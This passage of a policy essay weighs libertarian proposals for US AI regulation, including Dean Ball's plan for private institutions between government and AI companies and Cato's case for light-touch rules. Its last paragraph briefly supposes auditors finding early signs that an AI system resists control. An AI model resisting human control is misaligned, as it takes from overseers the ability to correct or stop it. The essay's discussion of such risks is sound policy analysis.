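The last reason matters most for libertarians. Ball fears that the agencies will try to keep the best AI for themselves and whomever they trust, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He complains that libertarians who share this fear have mostly denied that the risks exist, which at best gains them a little time. He wants them to define the state's role narrowly while they still can. His own plan would put private institutions between the government and the companies. He describes its aim in the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference". Governments would get some control, and the feeling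 of control, but not too much.

Recent history supports Ball on timing. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 2001, and many members had no time to read it. If AI executives are right to expect a major cyberattack within a year, Congress could write an AI law in similar haste. Security agencies are already involved. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads the task force, with the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its other leaders. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, Americans already have some of the restrictions of a licensing law without the limits a statute could place on those restrictions.

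Yet a narrow law can grow into a broad one. The top rate of the modern US income tax rose from 7 percent when it was introduced in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, during the First World War. Amodei says governments should lay the foundations now for a stronger response later. Private institutions might not restrain a determined president either, particularly if they needed government approval to operate, and the companies they oversee might capture them.

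A law that did what Ball wants would also have to stop officials from bypassing it with procurement rules or emergency powers, like those the Pentagon used or threatened to use against Anthropic. None of the four proposals is mainly about limiting the government, though Anthropic's reliance on the courts comes closest.

The Cato Institute's Juan Londono prefers milder rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that heavy-handed bills would have to survive a veto from an administration that favors a light touch, which leaves room for modest rules. Writing in the Washington Examiner, Londono adds that a light touch allows for some action but avoids rigid rules that could smother the technology before people understand its benefits. This puts Cato near the mild end of the scale, alongside disclosure and the voluntary accord and well short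 of licensing.

Londono's tactics could work for a while, since Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. But a libertarian who relies on the veto is betting that no attack changes the president's mind before the 2028 election, and that the next president will also oppose regulation.

Neither Ball nor Londono has a plan for the kind of superintelligence MIRI fears. Ball's institutions might still help, because auditors who test models for cyberattacks could also find early signs that a system resists control. But an auditor's report can't stop a company in another country, or one at home that is willing to go bankrupt. If auditors found such signs, a libertarian who had accepted Ball's narrow law would have to decide whether to support a broader one.
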